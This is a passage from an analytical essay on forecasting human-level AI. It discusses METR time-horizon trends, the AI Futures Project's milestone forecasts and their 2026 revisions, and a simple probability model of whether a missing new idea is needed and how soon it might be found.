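| Using websites and computer programs by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | different method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

METR found no area in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. The video tests didn't fit the measure because questions about longer videos aren't necessarily harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 per cent of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67 per cent of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes.

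A slow doubling time can delay a forecast much more than a low horizon. If models are 50 times worse at using a computer by sight but improve at the same rate, they are 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at four months per doubling. If they improve as slowly as Tesla's software did, a hundredfold increase in horizon takes 11 years instead of a little over two.

Computer use was a case of the first kind. Many of the failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that leading systems in 2025 solved a little over 40 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. People solved about 73 per cent, typically in less than two minutes each. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 73 per cent on a revised version of the test. Developers also trained models on computer use directly, so this doesn't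 show that skill at programming transferred to using a mouse.

Weak generalisation delays human-level AI by a couple of years if most other work is like computer use, but the delay could be over a decade if much of it is like driving. METR's comparison doesn't show which is more common. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from such tests. The tests also favour work that a computer can score easily, which is where RL works best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found evidence of recent acceleration in measures focused on programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

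### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doesn't apply the software trend directly to all work. Its model has a series of milestones:

- With an Automated Coder, an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best in the world.
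- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

Each step depends on generalisation. A model that does well on tidy programming tests has to do well on real software too, then learn to judge which research is worth doing, and then become good at work unrelated to AI.

At first the model used METR's time horizon to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, which required a guess about how long the horizon must be before AI can replace engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years of human work to one, at 80 per cent success, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by six months. He had also lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months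 to 4. A one-year horizon was about nine doublings away, so this brought the date forward by roughly another 14 months. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the group thought the method had "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They began to rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. These estimates are closer to real work, though they often depend on engineers' own reports.

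OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks without help. It is some of the best evidence on how benchmark success translates into research.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, which is not far from the benchmark trend, although the level is much lower. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough calculations from two data points for each month, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range that OpenAI measured.

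Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar figure by another method. He estimates an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and calculates that benchmark trends would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that real progress is far slower than the forecasts imply. That is true at 80 per cent success but much less clear at 50 per cent, where the OpenAI figures show rapid growth.

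The difference probably comes from the variety of the work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If agents keep failing at some kinds of task, however short, their success rate on short tasks will stay low even as they manage longer tasks of other kinds. That unevenness would then limit the 80 per cent horizon more than task length does. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers tend to give better agents harder work.

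In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because of a study by METR inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November.

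All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Their simpler methods mostly give similar dates. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does gives late 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, comes from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up.

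This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from the same company and all extend recent trends. METR warned that Anthropic's index consists of easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't examine it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

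The group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75 per cent. The November forecast may be too fast for a similar reason if judgement improves more slowly than coding, as results on METR's newest tasks suggest. But the group's more cautious model had just underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research.

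### If a new idea is necessary

None of these methods includes an explicit estimate of how likely it is that human-level AI needs a new idea, or of how long that idea would take to find. A simple model with these two unknowns, using assumed numbers, can illustrate how much each matters.

Let p be the probability that a new idea is necessary, and h the chance of finding it in any one year, given that it is necessary and nobody has found it yet. If no new idea is necessary, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years. If one is necessary, suppose human-level AI follows as soon as somebody finds it. The chance that nobody finds it in ten years is (1 − h)^10, so

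chance within ten years = (1 − p) × 0.9 + p × (1 − (1 − h)^10).

With h at 10 per cent, there is a 65 per cent chance of finding the idea within the decade, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35. If p is 50 per cent, the total is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.65 ≈ 78 per cent.

| | h = 10% a year | h = 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| p = 50% | 78% | 58% |
| p = 90% | 68% | 33% |

Someone who is almost sure that current methods won't be enough, but thinks researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding what is missing, should still expect human-level AI within ten years. Raising the probability that current methods fall short from 50 to 90 per cent lowers the probability of human-level AI within ten years by only 10 percentage points. If the yearly chance of discovery is 3 per cent, the same change lowers it by 25 points. Believing that an ingredient is missing therefore implies a late date only for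 someone who also believes it will be hard to find.

At an h of about 21 per cent, p makes no difference, because the chance of finding the idea within ten years is also 90 per cent. Someone with a p of 90 per cent should think human-level AI will more likely than not take longer than ten years only if their h is below 6 per cent. With a p of 50 per cent, their h would have to be about 1 per cent or less.

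This helps explain why experts who agree about what is missing can give such different dates. Most of them say a lot about p and very little about h. A model's failure at a new kind of puzzle is a reason to raise p, but it isn't evidence of how soon researchers will solve the problem.

### Estimating the chance of discovery

One way to estimate h is from the record of AI research. By one count, the field has had three very large changes of method since 2012, or about one every five years: training deep networks on graphics chips, the transformer (the network design behind current language models), and the use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. If each future change on that scale had a one-in-three chance of supplying the missing ability, h would be around 7 per cent. Others would count different advances, and the one-in-three chance is a guess.

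Another approach starts from how long people have already searched without success. A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised gives the chance that something will happen in the next M years, if it has failed to happen in N years and nothing else is known about it:

M / (N + M + 1).

The answer depends heavily on when the search began. AI became a research field in 1956, which makes N about 70 and gives a 12 per cent chance of success in the next ten years. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, gives 40 per cent. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used more elaborate versions of this reasoning to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 per cent.

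Counting years ignores the growth in the number of researchers. Suppose the total effort has doubled every five years and continues to do so. The next ten years will then contain three times as much effort as all of history so far. Applying the same rule to effort instead of time gives a 75 per cent chance of success in those ten years.

| What the rule counts | Chance of finding the idea in ten years | Equivalent h | Chance of human-level AI in ten years if p = 90% |
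|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | 12% | 1.3% | 20% |
| Years since 2012 | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| Effort, doubling every five years | 75% | 13% | 77% |

These estimates differ by a factor of ten, so they can't settle the matter. Counting effort seems better in principle than counting years, because ideas come from work. But it treats every hour of work as equally useful. Recent hours may be less useful, because later ideas may be harder to find and most of the new researchers work on improving current methods, not on replacing them. The early decades may also deserve less weight, because much of that work was done without enough computing power to test an idea of this kind.

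AI could also do some of the searching. If it doubled the speed of the search, ten years would achieve what would otherwise take twenty. With an h of 3 per cent and a p of 90 per cent, the chance of human-level AI within the decade would rise from 33 to 50 per cent. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also about a doubling, but it concerns progress on well-defined tasks, which don't include finding a new way to learn.

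The evidence on new ideas is less encouraging. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff told the company the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had still come mostly from people. There were some exceptions in pre-training, where one researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the models at choosing which ideas to pursue, but was not at all sure this would last.

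METR ran a more controlled test using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models tried to improve on a record that people had already cut from 45 minutes to under two. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, whereas people had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The contest's organiser thought around 70 per cent of the models' ideas were usable, but many weren't very original. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are now several releases old.

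If human-level AI needs a new idea because current models generalise poorly, those models may also be poor at finding an idea unlike anything in their training. A forecaster with a high p should therefore be cautious about raising h because of AI assistance. This caution applies less to running experiments, where AI could still help human researchers test their own ideas much faster.

### An idea that takes years to scale

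In the model, human-level AI follows as soon as somebody finds the idea, which is too optimistic. New methods usually need larger experiments, new software and a lot of trial and error. If this took four years, only ideas found in the first six years would lead to human-level AI within ten. If p is 90 per cent, the chance of that would fall from 68 to 51 per cent when h is 10 per cent, and from 33 to 24 per cent when h is 3 per cent.

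The delay between a method's first appearance and its major successes has varied a great deal. LeCun trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, but they didn't win the leading image-recognition contest until 2012, when there were enough labelled pictures and fast enough chips. The transformer appeared in 2017, and GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are both built on it, followed in 2020 and 2023. Reasoning models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad ten months after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Delays may have become shorter because developers now have huge data centres where they can try a promising method straight away. A method that had to learn from months of real work would benefit less from those data centres.

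The missing idea may already exist, in a paper few people have read or a method that works only in small experiments. Greenblatt's proposal to train models on a great many unfamiliar situations, so that they get better at learning, could be an example. The date would then depend on how much more computing power the method needs and how soon a developer commits to it, rather than on h. If the method needed a thousand times as much computing power as developers now use, and the supply grew fivefold a year, they would have enough in a little over four years. If the idea doesn't yet exist and h is 10 per cent, it takes nearly seven years to reach an even chance of finding it.
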